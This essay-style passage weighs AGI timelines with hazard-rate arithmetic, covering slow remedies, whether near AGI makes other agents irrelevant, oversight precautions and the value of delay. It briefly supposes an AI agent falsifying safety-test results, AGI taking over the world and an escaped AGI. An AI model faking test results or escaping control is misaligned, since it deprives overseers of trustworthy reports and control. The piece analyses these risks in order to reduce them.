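### A remedy ten years sooner

Benson-Tilsen uses hazard rates to argue that slow remedies, such as human intelligence amplification, are worth pursuing even if AGI may come soon. Suppose that a remedy would be ready in year 50, and that extra money could make it ready in year 40. The extra money helps only if AGI would have arrived during those ten years. With a hazard of 5%, the chance of that is

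0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 12.9% − 7.7% ≈ 5 percentage points

With a hazard of 10%, which he considers extremely aggressive, the result is about 1 point, and with 2% it would be about 8. He thinks reducing extinction risk by even one point is very valuable, and few people work on enhancement, so an additional person might make more difference there than in a crowded field.

The arithmetic is correct, but it makes the strong assumptions that AGI will cause extinction unless the remedy comes first and that the remedy will remove the danger completely. If AGI had a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe and the remedy worked half the time, the 5 points would shrink to about 0.8. Benson-Tilsen would reject the 30%, because he thinks aligning AGI is extremely hard.

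AGI in his sense would probably take over the world. The AI in Lifland and colleagues' forecast could beat every human expert without being able to do that, so their dates don't give the hazard his calculation needs. He doubts that anyone should be very confident of AGI within 15 years, partly because today's models seem to have learned most of their skills from human examples. That argument became weaker in 2026, when AI solved hundreds of open maths problems whose solutions nobody had written down. Mathematical solutions are easy to check, though, so he could still be right about other kinds of thinking.

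The calculation also assumes that working on the remedy doesn't bring AGI closer. That assumption is weak for enhanced people, who might speed up AI research. If the faster programme raised the yearly hazard from 5% to 6%, the chance of reaching year 40 without AGI would be 8.4%, compared with a 7.7% chance of reaching year 50 under the slower programme. Nearly all the benefit would be gone. Above a hazard of about 6.2%, the faster programme would do more harm than good, and nobody can measure the hazard accurately enough to detect a difference of little more than one percentage point.

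### Does near AGI make other agents irrelevant?

Even if AGI is near, other new agents don't matter only if they arrive after AGI, AGI settles the outcome for good, and the work of creating them doesn't affect how AGI turns out. Many people conclude that these agents don't matter without considering those conditions.

Uplifted animals come closest to meeting all three conditions, mainly because they would arrive so late. Enhanced people meet the first condition if the short forecasts are right. The third is less certain, because long before any child grew up, a large programme to create them would attract money and talent, some of which might otherwise have gone into AI safety or AI companies. Brain emulations could arrive soon after AGI if AGI did the research, but AGI would already have changed the world by then.

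The inference fails at the first step for AI agents created now, and some of them will help to build AGI. An agent that falsifies the results of a safety test in 2027 might do more damage than one that did so in 2020, because people would have less time to notice. The nearer AGI is, the more it matters which AI agents people create in the meantime, even though a forecast of early AGI makes the chimpanzees irrelevant.

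The second condition is where Kapoor and colleagues' argument makes the largest difference. Suppose that the hazard is 5%, so that AGI arrives within 40 years in 87% of possible futures, and that it settles the outcome in only half of those. In the other half it is a powerful technology in a world that still has elections, courts and property. A newcomer that appears in year 40 would then find the outcome still open in

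13% + 0.5 × 87% ≈ 56%

of futures. If AGI always settled the outcome, the figure would be 13%. In this example, whether institutions survive AGI matters more than any plausible change in its date. If the hazard were 10% instead of 5%, the 56% would fall only to 51%.

A short timeline therefore makes other agents irrelevant only if AGI also ends the competition. Lifland and colleagues seem to believe something like this about a misaligned AI that improves itself. Someone who accepts their dates but expects institutions to survive should still care about new agents, including quite slow ones.

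### Choices that suit early and late AGI

Some precautions are useful on almost any timeline, so nobody has to settle on a date before acting. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, November 2025), written by people from both sides of the argument, recommends keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own, making developers disclose more, and paying for independent audits. It also recommends that governments be able to track what AI companies are doing and prevent them from letting AI improve itself unmonitored.

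Safeguards such as keeping an engineer in charge of a power grid may be the only protections in place if AGI comes in 2027. If it comes in 2050, they would still prevent ordinary accidents, and people would have had decades to improve them. They cost money in either case, since the power company pays a salary that a rival might save, and it pays that salary for longer if AGI comes late.

Resilience also helps on both timelines. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is safer from an escaped AGI, a criminal using today's models, and a flooded server room.

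The value of a long pause in AI development depends more on timing. A pause is most valuable if dangerous AI is close. If AGI is decades away, a pause now would delay benefits and might collapse before the danger arrived. Benson-Tilsen also asks what people would do with the time. A pause only postpones the danger unless someone is working on a remedy. If a remedy is on its way, getting it a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

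This is a reason to start some slow projects even if you expect AGI soon. If the hazard is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, a remedy that came ten years sooner would remove about 4.6 percentage points of risk on Benson-Tilsen's assumptions. Nearly 90% of that benefit comes from futures in which the hazard is 2%. Like fire insurance, such a project is useful only in unlikely cases. It makes sense to fund some of these projects, but it would be a mistake to spend the whole budget on them when there are signs of immediate danger.

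### The value of waiting

Because creating a new kind of agent is hard to reverse, waiting can be worthwhile even when the odds look good. Suppose that a newcomer is equally likely to turn out helpful, with a benefit of 10, or harmful, with a cost of 8. If people create it now, they can expect

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1

which looks like a reason to go ahead. But suppose that after ten years they would know which kind it was. They would then create only the helpful kind, and could expect 0.5 × 10 = 5. Even if the delay halved the benefit, waiting would be worth 2.5, more than twice as much as acting now.

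The example depends on people learning something during the wait. With an annual hazard of 10%, there is a 65% chance that AGI will arrive within ten years. If it does, people will know much more about whether they can live safely alongside another intelligent agent. With a hazard of 2%, the chance is only 18%. People who expect AGI soon therefore have an especially good reason to postpone uplift, because they expect to get the most important evidence soon.

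Research can often go ahead while the irreversible step is postponed. Scientists can learn to grow human eggs from blood cells, test the eggs for damage and use the knowledge to treat infertility without producing an enhanced child. Parents and governments could wait to decide whether to create such children until they know more about AI. But knowledge is also hard to take back. Once the method is safe and cheap, clinics in one country might use it to create enhanced children even if another country's government wanted to wait.

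Waiting is a poor choice for agents that are useful only before AGI. An AI that audits other AI systems would be worth very little if it were ready a year too late. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any year that it hasn't already, each year of delay carries a 10% chance of missing the period when the auditing AI would be useful. Deploying such an AI is also easier to undo than most of the alternatives, because an auditing organization that keeps the model on its own computers can switch it off if it misbehaves.
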